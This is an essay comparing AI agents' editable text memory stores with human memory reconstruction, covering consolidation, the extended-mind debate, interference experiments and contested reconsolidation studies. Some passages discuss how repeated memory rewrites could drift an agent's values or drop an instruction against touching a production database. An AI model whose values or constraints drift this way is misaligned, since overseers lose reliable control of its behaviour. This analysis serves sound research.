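# How AI agents' editable text memory differs from human memory reconstruction

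## Human remembering and an agent's text memory

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that the model can use tools and work through a task over many steps. Many agents also keep notes, such as what a user prefers or which repair failed last week, in text files that the agent can open in later sessions. Over time the model edits, merges and shortens these files. Builders call the files memory and borrow terms from the study of human memory to describe them: "episodic" for notes about events, "semantic" for notes about facts, and "consolidation" for when the model tidies up.

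Unlike an agent reading its notes, a person who recalls an event rebuilds the memory from fragments, and the rebuilding can change it. How much of what psychologists have found about people also holds for an agent with a folder of notes is therefore an open question. The answer matters most for values, because several writers already use human memory research to predict whether an agent with a long memory will keep the values its makers gave it.

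### What happens when a person remembers

The usual account of human remembering has four stages: encoding, storage, consolidation and recall. Encoding turns only part of an experience into a memory trace, or engram, the physical change that the experience leaves in the brain. Attention and the task at hand determine which part is encoded, and *Distinct mechanisms and functions of episodic memory* describes what remains as the gist of the episode. Storage is the persistence of the trace. Consolidation is the biological process that stabilizes a new trace within hours and then reorganizes it over weeks to years.

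In the standard view of that slower reorganization, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, at first serves as an index to pieces of the memory scattered across the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. The links among the pieces then strengthen until a cue can reactivate the pieces without the hippocampus. *Has the concept of systems consolidation outlived its usefulness?* describes and questions this view, and a rival theory holds that vivid recollection always depends on the hippocampus. Neither theory involves the brain storing a finished copy of the memory.

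Recall begins when a cue, such as a question or a familiar street, reactivates a memory trace. The person then constructs a scene around that trace. *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation* (Spens and Burgess, 2024) gives the example of someone who sees an unfamiliar animal in a forest. In this model, the brain stores the animal in detail but stores the forest as a pointer to what the person already knows about forests. At recall, general knowledge fills in the forest, so the recollection may include trees the person never saw. Psychologists use the term "reconstruction" for building a memory at recall from stored fragments, general knowledge and present cues.

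*Distinct mechanisms and functions of episodic memory* accepts that retrieval constructs much of a memory, but argues that a trace of the original event must still play a causal part in the reconstruction. Some philosophers hold a "simulationist" account, in which a reliable capacity to simulate the past is enough for remembering and no trace is required. That account comes close to saying that people make their memories up. The paper's position is the more useful one here because it allows for accurate memories and for a particular kind of error, in which people fill gaps with whatever is typical.

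*Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (Spens and Burgess, 2026) uses a computer simulation to show how reconstruction can change a memory. A language model stood in for the neocortex and was given 500 very short stories. A second network, representing the hippocampus, stored a compressed code for the gist of each story and, in the full version of the model, the few phrases that were hardest for the language model to predict. In one story, a woman called Jane oversleeps on her first day in a new job, arrives an hour late and makes a poor impression. When the story was rebuilt from the gist code alone, Jane also missed her alarm and got lost on the way to the office. After the network had learned many more stories, its version had Jane saving up for a house.

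That run left out the surprising phrases, which exaggerates the effect, and Jane's story is a simulation, so it isn't evidence about people. But Spens and Burgess also compared 2,779 written accounts of events from people's own lives with 1,319 retellings from months later. The retellings were less concrete, less detailed and less specific. Nobody had a recording of the original events, so the comparison can't show how much of what remained was wrong.

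### What happens when an agent uses its notes

A language model on its own has no memory of earlier sessions. Training fixes its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, anything new since training has to reach the model through its input. This input is called the context, and it is the text the model processes while producing an answer. The context is limited in size and disappears when the session ends.

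A memory store keeps information across sessions in text files or entries outside the model, which the agent can read and write. A simple example is the store that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, offers to developers. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context by default, but a developer can attach a store, a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as an ordinary directory. The agent opens, searches and edits these documents with the same file tools it uses for everything else. Its instructions include a short note on where the directory is and what the store is for. One store holds at most 2,000 documents of up to 100 kB each, and Anthropic advises using many small files rather than a few large ones. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the company chose this design because agents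 use memory best when it builds on tools they already know.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the whole cycle as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step *t*, the agent receives an input *x*, such as a user's message, and uses the function *R* to read the relevant part of its memory *M*. The model π then produces an action *a*, taking the agent's current goals *g* into account. The function *U* updates the memory based on the input, the action, the feedback *o* from the environment and any reward signal *r*. The model's weights, θ, have no time index because, in the kind of agent described here, they stay fixed after training while the memory changes from step to step.

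Du points out that *U* summarizes, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes, as well as adding lines to the end of a file. Even the first note contains only what the system selected. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates the "formation" of a memory, in which the system extracts what may be useful later, from its "evolution", in which the system merges that extract with what it already holds. The raw record, a complete log of what the agent saw and did, is separate from these memories, and a system may or may not keep it.

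Rewriting here means replacing stored text with a new version that the model has composed. Builders often call this consolidation, and Anthropic calls one form of it dreaming. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a procedure in which a Claude model reads an existing store and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions, then produces a new store. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest value and adds insights of its own. The old store stays unchanged, and the developer can discard the new one. The model composes the new store afresh, to the point that an instruction to change one particular sentence generally has no effect.

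Terms for human memory fit agents only loosely. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, uses them to sort design questions but warns against reading more into them, since an episode that an agent retrieves is an engineered record, not a recollection. Spens and Burgess borrow in the other direction, using the "retrieval-augmented generation" in the title of their later paper as a model of human recall. In this engineering technique, a program fetches stored text and puts it into a language model's context.

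### One remark, remembered twice

As a hypothetical illustration, suppose a user who is planning a trip in January tells both a friend and an agent with a memory store, "I'd rather not fly in winter if I can avoid it."

A year later somebody asks the friend whether to book flights for a winter wedding. She might answer, "Better not, she hates flying. I think she got stuck in the snow once." Her answer keeps the topic but drops the condition, turns a mild preference into a strong one, and adds snow from general knowledge of winter travel. She might also remember the remark correctly or, quite likely, not remember it at all. *Remembering conversation in group settings* (Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people, after one week, could freely recall 12.7% of what their conversation partner had said and 16.7% of what they had said themselves.

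There is also some reason to expect "if I can avoid it" to be lost first. *Hedges enhance memory but inhibit retelling* (2012) reports that listeners who retold what they had heard were less likely to pass on a detail that the speaker had hedged. As the title indicates, the hedge did not weaken their memory, so the friend may remember more than she repeats. Those details were quantities, though, and people may retell a preference about flying differently.

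The agent's file might develop like this:

| Moment | What the file might say |
|---|---|
| First write, the same day | User would rather not fly in winter if there is another way. Said on 14 January while planning a trip to Oslo. |
| After one rewrite | User prefers not to fly in winter. |
| After two rewrites | Travel: avoids winter flights, likes trains. |
| After three rewrites | Travel: does not fly. Book trains. |

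The final version is false, though no single rewrite is a blunder. The first drops a condition and a date that look like clutter, the second merges the line with a note about a pleasant train journey in March, and the third shortens the result. Together, they also turn a report of what somebody said into an order to the agent. Text stores make this change easy because, as the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) observes, a fact, an episode and a skill are often the same kind of entry, with only a tag to tell them apart.

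Du gives a similar example in the opposite direction. An agent is told never to call the production database directly, and by the third round of summarizing the instruction has disappeared because it came up only once. Du calls this "summarization drift" and says it matches problems people have reported with deployed assistants, but this example is also invented. Experiments are needed to show how often rewriting does this and to what kinds of content.

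The friend's memory and the file end up much alike, but they change in different ways. If nobody rewrites the file, the first note will read the same, letter for letter, in ten years, whereas the friend cannot keep a memory unchanged like this. The agent's operator may also have kept the transcript from January, and a rewrite that includes it can restore the condition. If the rewrite draws only on recent sessions, the model has only the shortened note to work from, which is closer to the friend's position.

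The agent does something like reconstruction even when it only reads its file. When it reads "if there is another way", it must decide whether a nine-hour train journey counts, which the file doesn't specify. The model fills the gap from its weights, much as the friend fills hers from what she knows about snow. The file stays the same unless the agent then writes its interpretation down. Researchers disagree about whether the friend's trace also stays the same when she recalls the remark. It may undergo reconsolidation, a proposed process in which a recalled memory becomes changeable and then stabilizes again.

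### Five properties that separate the two

The example turns on five properties of the agent's memory:

1. The store is explicit and readable. Anyone with access can open the file and see what it says about flying. To learn what the friend remembers, one has to ask her, and answering is itself an act of recall.
2. The store is versioned, meaning that the system saves earlier states and a reader can lay the third rewrite beside the first note.
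3. The store is separate from the weights. Editing the note leaves the model exactly as it was. The brain has no such border: in Spens and Burgess's account, replayed memories train the very network that later fills in the gaps.
4. An operator can freeze the store, so that the agent reads it but cannot change it, or audit who wrote what.
5. The model itself writes the summaries. What it keeps, drops and adds depends on what it finds typical or important.

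Four features of an agent's memory are reasons not to apply findings about human memory to agents: the text is readable, earlier versions are saved, the memory is separate from the model's weights, and the file can be frozen. A fifth feature is a reason to apply them. The model writes its own summaries, and its expectations enter the record there, as people's expectations enter their memories. All five are also design decisions. An agent is more like the friend if its builder saves no versions and discards the transcripts, and more like a notebook if the builder freezes the file.

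### Why the comparison bears on values

A person's memory and character are linked. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation* summarizes an influential theory of the self, which holds that a person's current goals and life story limit what they encode and what they can later retrieve, so remembering serves the continuity of identity as much as accuracy. Several writers extend this link to agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* opens its discussion of agent memory with people who lose their identity along with their memories. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) relies on the same theory of the self and concludes that an agent will keep its commitments consistently only if its memory is tied to something like a self, which current agents tend to lack over long sessions.

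*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) lists five things that an AI system must preserve to remain the same interlocutor over time, including its goals and its positions on facts and values. It compares most of them with human psychology or neuroscience. Natangelo argues that notes a program puts back into the prompt do not provide this continuity, because they never become part of a lasting state that carries an identity, and that larger models will not help. Natangelo supports this conceptual argument with case analyses and leaves measurement to others.

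On one reading of the human evidence, agents will be unstable because their memory is too unlike ours. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* raises a similar worry for the opposite reason. On this view, the danger grows as agents become more like people who learn on the job. A model without memory starts every session from the same place, but memory lets it accumulate beliefs and habits that may change its effective alignment, the fit between what it pursues and what its makers intended.

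Both predictions tie stability closely to memory, but at least one result suggests the link is weaker. *Elder-Sim* (2026), a platform on which language models play elderly patients, found that persistent memory alone did not materially improve the consistency of a simulated patient's personality. The proposed explanation is that memories of episodes preserve what happened but do not determine how the character judges and copes with events. Extra memories may even reduce consistency by giving the model more material to interpret in different ways. This finding comes from one platform and concerns personality in a role, which is not the same as an agent's values, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a long memory either cures or causes drift.

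*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that an external log becomes autobiographical memory only if past events enter the agent's values and its model of itself, rather than merely being retrieved as context. The note "does not fly" will change which tickets the agent books. If that is all it does, restoring the first note undoes the damage. But if an agent's values consist partly of the contents of its files, three careless rewrites can change those values without any change to its weights.

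## Separate written records and overlapping brain traces

Between sessions, a note such as "does not fly" doesn't fade, and the note about trains two lines below doesn't change it. A memory in the friend's brain is never static in this way. Psychologists and philosophers described this contrast for notebooks and archives long before language models had notes, and they argued about whether a notebook can be a memory at all. Their arguments apply to agents, with the complication that an agent's notes are like a notebook but the model that reads and writes them stores information more like a brain does.

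### Engrams and exograms

In 1991 the psychologist Merlin Donald used the word "exogram" for a memory record outside the brain, by analogy with the engram. *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity* (Sutton, 2010) summarizes his view that exograms last longer than engrams, hold more, move more easily between media and are searchable in more ways. Sutton adds that a notebook stores its entries separately. An entry has no activity of its own, no link to its neighbours unless somebody makes one, and no influence until somebody reads it. On the connectionist account, which models memory as a network of simple units whose connections change with learning, brain traces lie on top of one another in the same connections. They blend, interfere and affect whatever the network does, even when nobody is recalling them.

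A textbook toy network shows why. Let each cue be a list of numbers *k* with length 1, and each memory another list *v*. The network stores all its memories by adding them into a single table of weights:

$$W=\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Presenting cue *j* then returns

$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

The first term is the memory being recalled. The second is a share of every other memory whose cue resembles this one. If the cues for a trip to Oslo and a trip to Bergen overlap by 0.4, recalling Oslo also returns the Bergen memory, scaled by 0.4. No part of *W* stores only the Oslo memory, so correcting it generally disturbs the Bergen memory too. A file has no equivalent of the second term, so opening the Oslo note returns only that note.

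Real brains are far more complicated, and Sutton allows that some human memory may be less fluid than connectionists think. The two formats also don't correspond exactly to memory inside and outside the head. Medieval and Renaissance scholars trained themselves to place images at fixed spots in an imagined building, one item to a spot, so that they could recall the items in any order. Sutton treats these memory palaces as exograms inside the head. He also warns that external records needn't be as inert as Donald's list suggests, and imagines a replacement for a notebook that keeps updating and rearranging its own contents. An agent's memory store that is rewritten every night now fits that description reasonably well.

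An agent has both formats. Its store is discrete, while the weights of its model hold everything from training in overlapping form. The model also mixes the notes as it reads them. Attention, the operation by which a language model draws on its context, produces a weighted sum over the text so far:

$$\text{output}=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i>0,\quad \sum_i\alpha_i=1$$

In the standard form, no attention weight α is exactly zero. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that every entry therefore takes part in every attention computation, and that the mechanism cannot selectively exclude a stale one. Training can make a stale entry's share tiny, but two notes stored separately on disk still compete for weight once both are in the model's context.

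### Otto's notebook

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) contains the best-known argument that a notebook can be part of somebody's memory. In its example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he carries everywhere and walks there too.

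Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, and that standing belief helps explain her walk there. Clark and Chalmers want to explain Otto's walk the same way. Saying instead that Otto only believes that the address is in his notebook would add an unnecessary step about the notebook to every explanation of what he does. Their argument rests on what they and later writers call the parity principle, which holds that a process that would count as cognitive inside the head also counts as cognitive outside it.

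They name four features that make Otto's case convincing:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant.
2. Its information is directly available to him without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds in it.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers have doubts about the fourth condition, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. But without it, the remaining conditions count far too much information as belief. The philosopher Robert Rupert objected in 2004 that anyone with a telephone would then believe every number that directory assistance could read out.

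An agent with a memory store mostly has the first two features, since its file tools make the notes available and a developer can load them into every session. Whether the model automatically accepts what it reads depends on the model and its instructions. The fourth feature is harder to satisfy because a developer, a user or another agent with write access can add lines that the model never considered. Nobody knows whether "consciously" applies to a language model, either.

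Clark and Chalmers describe a case that fits agents better than it fits people. Twin Otto is a physical duplicate of Otto from the skin inwards, but his notebook wrongly gives the museum's address as 51st Street. He walks there, and Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believes the museum is on 51st Street. For people this is a thought experiment, but many copies of one model run every day with identical weights and different text memories, and one copy books trains while another books flights. A reader may not want to call this a difference in belief, but the weights alone don't explain which ticket an agent books.

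### Michaelian's reply

Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, starts by checking the four features against biological memory and finds that only constant access holds. People store what is relevant to them, including things they never believed. Their records change during encoding and consolidation, and may change again after retrieval. People don't automatically accept what comes to mind, but judge it by signs such as how detailed it is or how easily it came. Much of what a brain stores must also be out of reach at any given moment, because a cue that brought back everything would overwhelm the person. Loader (2013), in *Is my memory an extended notebook?*, similarly objects that the Otto story treats Inga's own memory as if it were a notebook. If so, that would explain why the two seem alike.

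Michaelian then loosens the criteria until they fit real memory, and finds that Otto's notebook still passes. He takes this to mean that lists of features miss the point, and asks instead what memory is for. His argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

- **P1:** Function determines whether two things are the same kind of memory.
- **P2:** The function of biological memory is to construct useful representations.
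- **P3:** The function of external memory is to preserve information unchanged.
- **Conclusion:** External memory is not memory, much as fool's gold is not gold.

Clark and Chalmers can hardly reject P1, since their parity principle already treats function as decisive and location as irrelevant. Michaelian identifies a biological trait's function by what natural selection favoured it for, and a technology's function by how it operates and how people designed it.

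Michaelian's argument about brains rests mostly on P2. He cites evidence that remembering uses the same brain network as imagining the future, navigating and working out what other people think. The brain would make a poor archive of personal episodes, but fragments are enough if it keeps episodes as raw material for imagining what might happen next. For memory of facts, he relies on the connectionist account, in which traces that share connections tend to change.

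A system that preserved nothing would have nothing to construct from. Michaelian replies that the brain does preserve some information, but only to support construction. He admits that any discussion of function is somewhat speculative, and it's hard to see what experiment could settle whether preservation is a function in its own right or a means to another one. The agent raises a problem for P3, where evidence is easier to get.

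In support of P3, Michaelian notes that people use paper for exact copies, for items unrelated to anything they know, for things they might need one day, and for things they won't need for years but mustn't lose. Paper is bad for other uses. Otto will have trouble finding entries, have to sort through outdated ones, and face a mass of disconnected facts. An append-only log has the same advantages and drawbacks for an agent.

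Those drawbacks are also why builders have agents rewrite their notes. In the formation and evolution steps that Hu and colleagues describe, the system chooses what to store and what to keep by expected usefulness, much as the brain does by relevance in Michaelian's account. By Michaelian's own rule for technologies, the purpose of such a store isn't to preserve information unchanged.

### If Otto burned the old pages

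Suppose Otto starts reading through his notebook and the day's loose notes every night, writing a new notebook in his own words, and burning the old one. He leaves out what he doesn't expect to need. One evening he merges the museum on 53rd Street and the dentist on 51st into "places to go: low 50s", which is shorter and fine for most purposes. The next morning he searches 52nd Street, because his notebook no longer gives either address.

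P1 and P2 still hold in this case, because function still decides the matter and nothing about brains has changed. P3 fails because Otto now rewrites his notebook each night based on what he thinks he will need.

Rewriting alone would not refute P3. A monk who copies a crumbling manuscript word for word and then burns the original is still preserving the text, and his copying errors are failures at that job. Otto's "low 50s," by contrast, comes from doing his job as he understands it. P3 still holds for an agent's store if the agent is told to move entries into a new format with their wording intact, but not if it is told to merge entries and add insights, as in Anthropic's dreaming procedure.

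Michaelian could fairly reply that the notebook itself still only preserves what is written in it from one midnight to the next, and that Otto's brain does all the constructing. The same is true of agents, whose files don't change until a model edits them. But then Inga's memory should be compared with Otto and the notebook together, and together they do construct memories.

His conclusion covers only existing external memories, and a footnote allows for external stores that use some form of distributed storage. He was writing in 2012, before language models were rewriting people's notes. A text store rewritten by a model is one of the possibilities he left open, but the footnote doesn't mention this kind, in which storage stays discrete and the model does the construction when it rewrites the text. Stores made of vectors or weights are closer to what he had in mind.

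Even this Otto's memory differs from Inga's. His pages don't change during the day, and he could have kept the old ones, whereas Inga had no way to keep earlier versions of her memories. An agent can also edit one file without changing the others, but adding a memory to the toy network changes what it returns for every similar cue.

### Rupert's interference test

Function is hard to pin down in an argument. Rupert proposed an easier test, which is to check whether the external store shows the effects that psychologists find in human memory. Michaelian credits Rupert with coming closest to a systematic comparison before Michaelian's own.

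His main example is interference. In a paired-associates experiment, people first learn a list of pairs, such as the names of husbands and wives. They are then told that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and they have to learn the new pairs. They learn these more slowly than the first list, because John still brings Sally to mind when the right answer is now Mary. Psychologists call this negative transfer, a form of proactive interference, in which old material disrupts new. When new material disrupts old, the interference is retroactive. If people can write both lists down and keep the second one on the table, they can look up John, find Mary, and answer correctly from the first trial.

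Rupert's other example is the generation effect. People remember the pair "cow, ball" better if they make up their own sentence connecting the two words than if they read somebody else's. In a notebook, the two sentences are equally easy to look up. Rupert concludes that human memory and external aids are different kinds of thing for scientific purposes, because effects that are unavoidable when people rely on their brains are at most optional when they rely on paper.

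One objection to Rupert's test is that it makes the quirks of human memory a requirement. Clark has said, according to Sutton, that the parity principle was meant to keep present-day human processes from setting the standard for what counts as cognitive. The objection has some force as a claim about the nature of mind. But whether human findings carry over to agents depends on those quirks, so Rupert's test is more useful here than Michaelian's.

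The store alone fails the test, as a notebook does. But an agent also has to read its store, and Rupert's prediction assumes that the reader looks at the list and sees Mary. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave language models a similar list, a stream of updates in which later values replaced earlier ones. They then asked for the final values, which appeared just before the question. Accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the number of overwritten values grew, and the wrong answers were earlier values. Telling the models to ignore the earlier input helped only a little. The models therefore behaved like Rupert's subjects without their notepads, even though their input contained the right answer.

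The resemblance to people does not extend to the direction of interference. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) tested 39 models and found that in every one, old material disrupted recall of new material more than the reverse. The difference was very large (*d* = 1.73), and people in paired-associate experiments typically show the opposite pattern. More than 97% of the models' wrong answers came with no sign of uncertainty. These results suggest that outdated notes left in an agent's memory are a greater concern than recent notes crowding out old ones, contrary to what the human pattern would predict. However, both experiments used artificial streams of updates, and notes with dates and explanations may give a model more help.

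A more recent test, *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026), used material closer to an agent's work. Its 14 short histories were modeled on the paired-associates experiment, each with an established fact, a legitimate update and a later distractor. A model given the complete history answered 46 of 56 questions correctly, against 51 of 56 in each of three other sets of histories. Some of the errors therefore arose in reading the record rather than in storing it. The five-question difference is small, however, and the score combines several kinds of mistake. Across all four sets, the model correctly answered every question about a fact's earlier value but did much worse on who had said what and in which order.

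In Ding and Wu's comparison of memory systems, LangMem and Graphiti have similar overall scores, at 65.2% and 62.5%, but differ in how well they recall current and previous values. LangMem, which consolidates aggressively, gave the current value correctly 80.4% of the time and the previous value 67.9% of the time. Graphiti, which keeps old values, scored 66.1% and 96.4%. The gap on previous values is the firmer of the two results. Keeping everything makes a written record faithful but gives the model more outdated values to confuse with the current one, while rewriting removes those values and loses the history. *Learning to Forget* proposes consolidation modelled on sleep as a remedy for proactive interference for much the same reason. The tradeoff isn't inevitable, though. A third system, A-MEM, answered every question about previous values correctly and was also the best of the six at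 accepting valid updates.

The generation effect probably doesn't carry over to agents at all. When a person makes up a sentence about a cow and a ball, the effort leaves a trace in the person's brain. When an agent writes a note, its weights don't change, and in the next session it reads its own sentence like any other text. A model might find its own phrasing easier to search for or interpret, but that benefit would come from the style, and a note written by another copy of the model would help just as much.

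### Do agents hold a veridical record?

In their December 2025 survey, Hu and colleagues write that people construct their memories, while most agent memory systems retrieve stored text word for word. These agents therefore have an accurate record of the past but cannot distort it, abstract from it or remodel it as people do.

The survey's statement is correct for an append-only log of raw transcripts, if "veridical" means true to what was said. Such a log also preserves the user's mistakes and the model's invented claims. As a description of agents in general, the statement is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey, whose formal model has agents extract, merge and discard information. The survey also describes a growing interest in systems that compose new memories on demand. One of the two works it cites for immutable storage is the Mem0 paper, but Ding and Wu class Mem0 among the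 systems that write, merge and invalidate facts as new material comes in.

If agents in general had accurate records of the past, they should at least be able to say what a fact was before it changed. The reader did this every time when given the full history, but only 71% of the time when given Mem0's memories. Some agents lose earlier facts by rewriting them, but retrieval can also fail when the record is intact. A plain retrieval system that kept the original sessions scored only 75%, because its search often failed to find the right ones.

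*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) treats each memory in a rewritten store as a conclusion the system derived from the history, rather than a record of it, and tests whether the history supports that conclusion. Some memories went beyond the passages they cited. For nearly 60% of those, the wider history contained the missing support, so the model had combined several remarks and cited too few of them. The rest lacked support even in the wider history. Flat contradictions of the history were relatively rare in the natural data. When the researchers deliberately distorted or removed memories, later answers changed substantially, though the test didn't feed those answers back into the store.

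Measuring how much distortion builds up over many rounds of rewriting requires other experiments. *Rethinking Memory in LLM based Agents* (2025), an earlier survey that also stresses the differences between human and agent memory, raises the concern that an agent that keeps reusing its own stored memories could slowly settle into one pattern of behaviour, a kind of implicit identity. The survey does not measure this effect, which could occur even with a perfectly accurate log if the agent keeps consulting the same few entries.

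## What recalling or reading does to a memory

An agent can read the same note repeatedly without changing it. Researchers have argued since the late 1960s about whether people can recall an event without changing their memory of it. The evidence that every recall rewrites the memory is weaker than the popularity of that view suggests. Drugs have weakened recalled memories in many animal experiments, but other laboratories failed to replicate two of the best-known demonstrations in people.

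### A tone, a shock and a drug

The brain has to make new proteins to stabilize a new memory, so a drug that blocks protein production soon after learning can stop the memory from lasting. On the traditional account, a memory is no longer vulnerable to such a drug once it has stabilized. In 2000, Nader and colleagues tested whether recall makes it vulnerable again. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. One or 14 days later, they played the tone again as a reminder, then infused the protein blocker anisomycin into the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* reports that the fear memory was intact four hours later but much weaker after 24 hours. The drug did not weaken the memory if the researchers gave it six hours after the reminder or without a reminder.

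The natural interpretation is that the reminder made the memory unstable again and the drug then kept the brain from storing it again. This is the central idea of reconsolidation theory. If the theory is right, other events, such as new learning, might also alter a memory in the hours after it is recalled.

Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, expected to reproduce the effect easily because they knew of no published failure with auditory fear memories in rodents. They ran seven experiments with four drugs and found no loss of fear in any of them. The combined data were about ten times more likely if the drugs did nothing to the memory than if they weakened it. But they injected the drugs into the body rather than the amygdala, so they didn't repeat Nader's experiment exactly. And in one of their checks,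 a protein-synthesis blocker that should have weakened a brand-new fear memory made the rats freeze more. The drugs did have other effects, such as on weight gain, so the null results are still evidence against the effect, but weaker evidence than seven experiments without these problems would provide.

*The standard reconsolidation protocol for auditory fear-conditioning does not account for fear* describes a different problem, which can arise when the reminder and the final test take place in the same surroundings. The drug may then disrupt something the animal learned there during the reminder instead of the old memory. The critique applies only to experiments with tones, and according to the paper, most of their results still fit reconsolidation.

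### Fear of a coloured square

Infusing protein blockers into volunteers' brains would be unethical, so many human studies use new learning to disturb the recalled memory. In 2010, Schiller, Monfils and colleagues reported preventing fear from returning this way in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*. Their participants saw blue and yellow squares, and one colour sometimes came with a mild shock to the wrist. The next day they went through extinction, in which the square appears repeatedly without a shock until the fear response fades. Extinction normally leaves the fear memory in place and adds a competing one, which is why fear tends to return.

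One group saw the square once, as a reminder, ten minutes before extinction. Another saw it six hours before, and a third had no reminder. A day later, fear came back in every group except the ten-minute one. When the team retested some of the participants after a year, that group still seemed protected. The study attracted a lot of attention because a treatment for traumatic memories that needs only a well-timed reminder would be very useful.

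Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, repeated the ten-minute and no-reminder conditions, following a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. They recruited 246 people and analysed 124, nearly three times as many as in the original two groups. Fear returned with and without the reminder. They measured fear by how much more the skin's electrical conductance rose for the shocked colour than for the safe one. This difference rose from 0.01 to 0.22 in the reminder group and from 0.01 to 0.17 in the other. Fear increased slightly more in the reminder group, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but the gap between the groups was not statistically significant (*d* = 0.17, *p* = 0.35).

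The replication also turned up a problem with the original paper, which reported excluding only 8% of participants although its stated rules would have removed about three-quarters of the first 35 people tested. When Chalkia's team asked about this, they learned that the original researchers had left out about half of everyone they enrolled, on what Schiller called "a judgment call" after seeing data from the first or second day (McIntosh and Chambers, 2020, *The three R's of scientific integrity*). Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) then reanalysed the original data using the published rules, the rules in a later correction, no exclusions at all, and the exclusions the team had actually made. Only the actual exclusions gave results resembling the published ones, and even then one critical difference between the groups was not significant. McIntosh and Chambers conclude that the original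 study should no longer count in the balance of evidence.

They add, fairly, that this doesn't discredit anyone else's work. A 2016 meta-analysis that Chalkia and colleagues discuss found a small-to-moderate benefit of reminders in people and no significant benefit for animals' fear memories. The larger effects tended to come from the smaller samples, which often means that small studies with null results went unpublished, although a statistical check for this called for no correction. Among looser replications of Schiller's experiment in people, Chalkia and colleagues list roughly as many successes as failures. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, reviewed 242 articles on the return of fear and judged the studies too varied to combine into a single estimate. Yet *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a 2025 review, still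 states that a reminder ten minutes before extinction works and one six hours before doesn't, a claim that appears to rest on the same disputed experiment.

### Sequences, lists and stories

Sweating at the sight of a yellow square is very different from remembering what a friend said about flying. Experiments on memory for skills, lists and life events are closer to what an agent keeps in its notes, but their results are also mixed.

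In 2003, Walker and colleagues had people learn to tap a short sequence of keys, such as 41342. The next day, 16 of them practised it briefly and went straight on to a new sequence. On the third day, their accuracy on the first sequence had fallen by about 57%, while people who had skipped the practice got better. *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation* (Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks, 2016) reports four repeats of this experiment with 64 people in all, including one repeat that used the original team's software. Average accuracy fell by less than 1%.

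Hardwicke and colleagues then tried strings resembling phone numbers and passwords, which 48 people had to recall outright. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the correct string. People who recalled the old string before learning a competing one scored 0.64 on the final test, compared with 0.49 for people who hadn't recalled it first. With so few people, the gap could be due to chance, but it runs against the theory and agrees with a large body of research showing that recalling something makes it easier to recall again.

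Other experiments support updating. *Controlling unwanted memories* describes one by Hupbach and colleagues, in which people learned 20 objects and, two days later, a second set. Those who were reminded of the first session before learning the second set later included objects from the second set when recalling the first. In *New Episodic Learning Interferes with the Reconsolidation of Autobiographical Memories*, Schwabe and Wolf (2009) asked people to recall experiences from their own lives and then memorize a story. A week later, their memory for the neutral experiences was worse, though not for the emotional ones. Memorizing the story had no such effect when people had not recalled the experiences first. More recently, *Post-retrieval noradrenergic activation impairs subsequent memory depending on cortico-hippocampal reactivation* reported that arousal after recall impaired later memory,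 depending on how strongly the brain had reinstated the original pattern of activity.

But van Schie, van Veen and colleagues (2017), in *Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, failed to repeat a similar success with pictures in a study of 96 people. The successes also have another possible explanation. Somebody who puts an object from the second set into the first may have two intact memories and confuse which is which. Kiley and Parks (2022), in *Mechanisms of Memory Updating*, found updating only when people were in the same mood at learning, at the reminder and at the final test. If the reminder session had rewritten the trace, the updating should still appear when people's mood changed at the test. Their result makes more sense if the mood was a cue that brought old and new material to mind together.

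Hardwicke and colleagues see this as the latest round of an old dispute about whether forgetting happens in storage or at retrieval. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can inspect a person's memory trace before and after recall. Experimenters see only performance, which can drop for either reason.

### Surprise, age and strength

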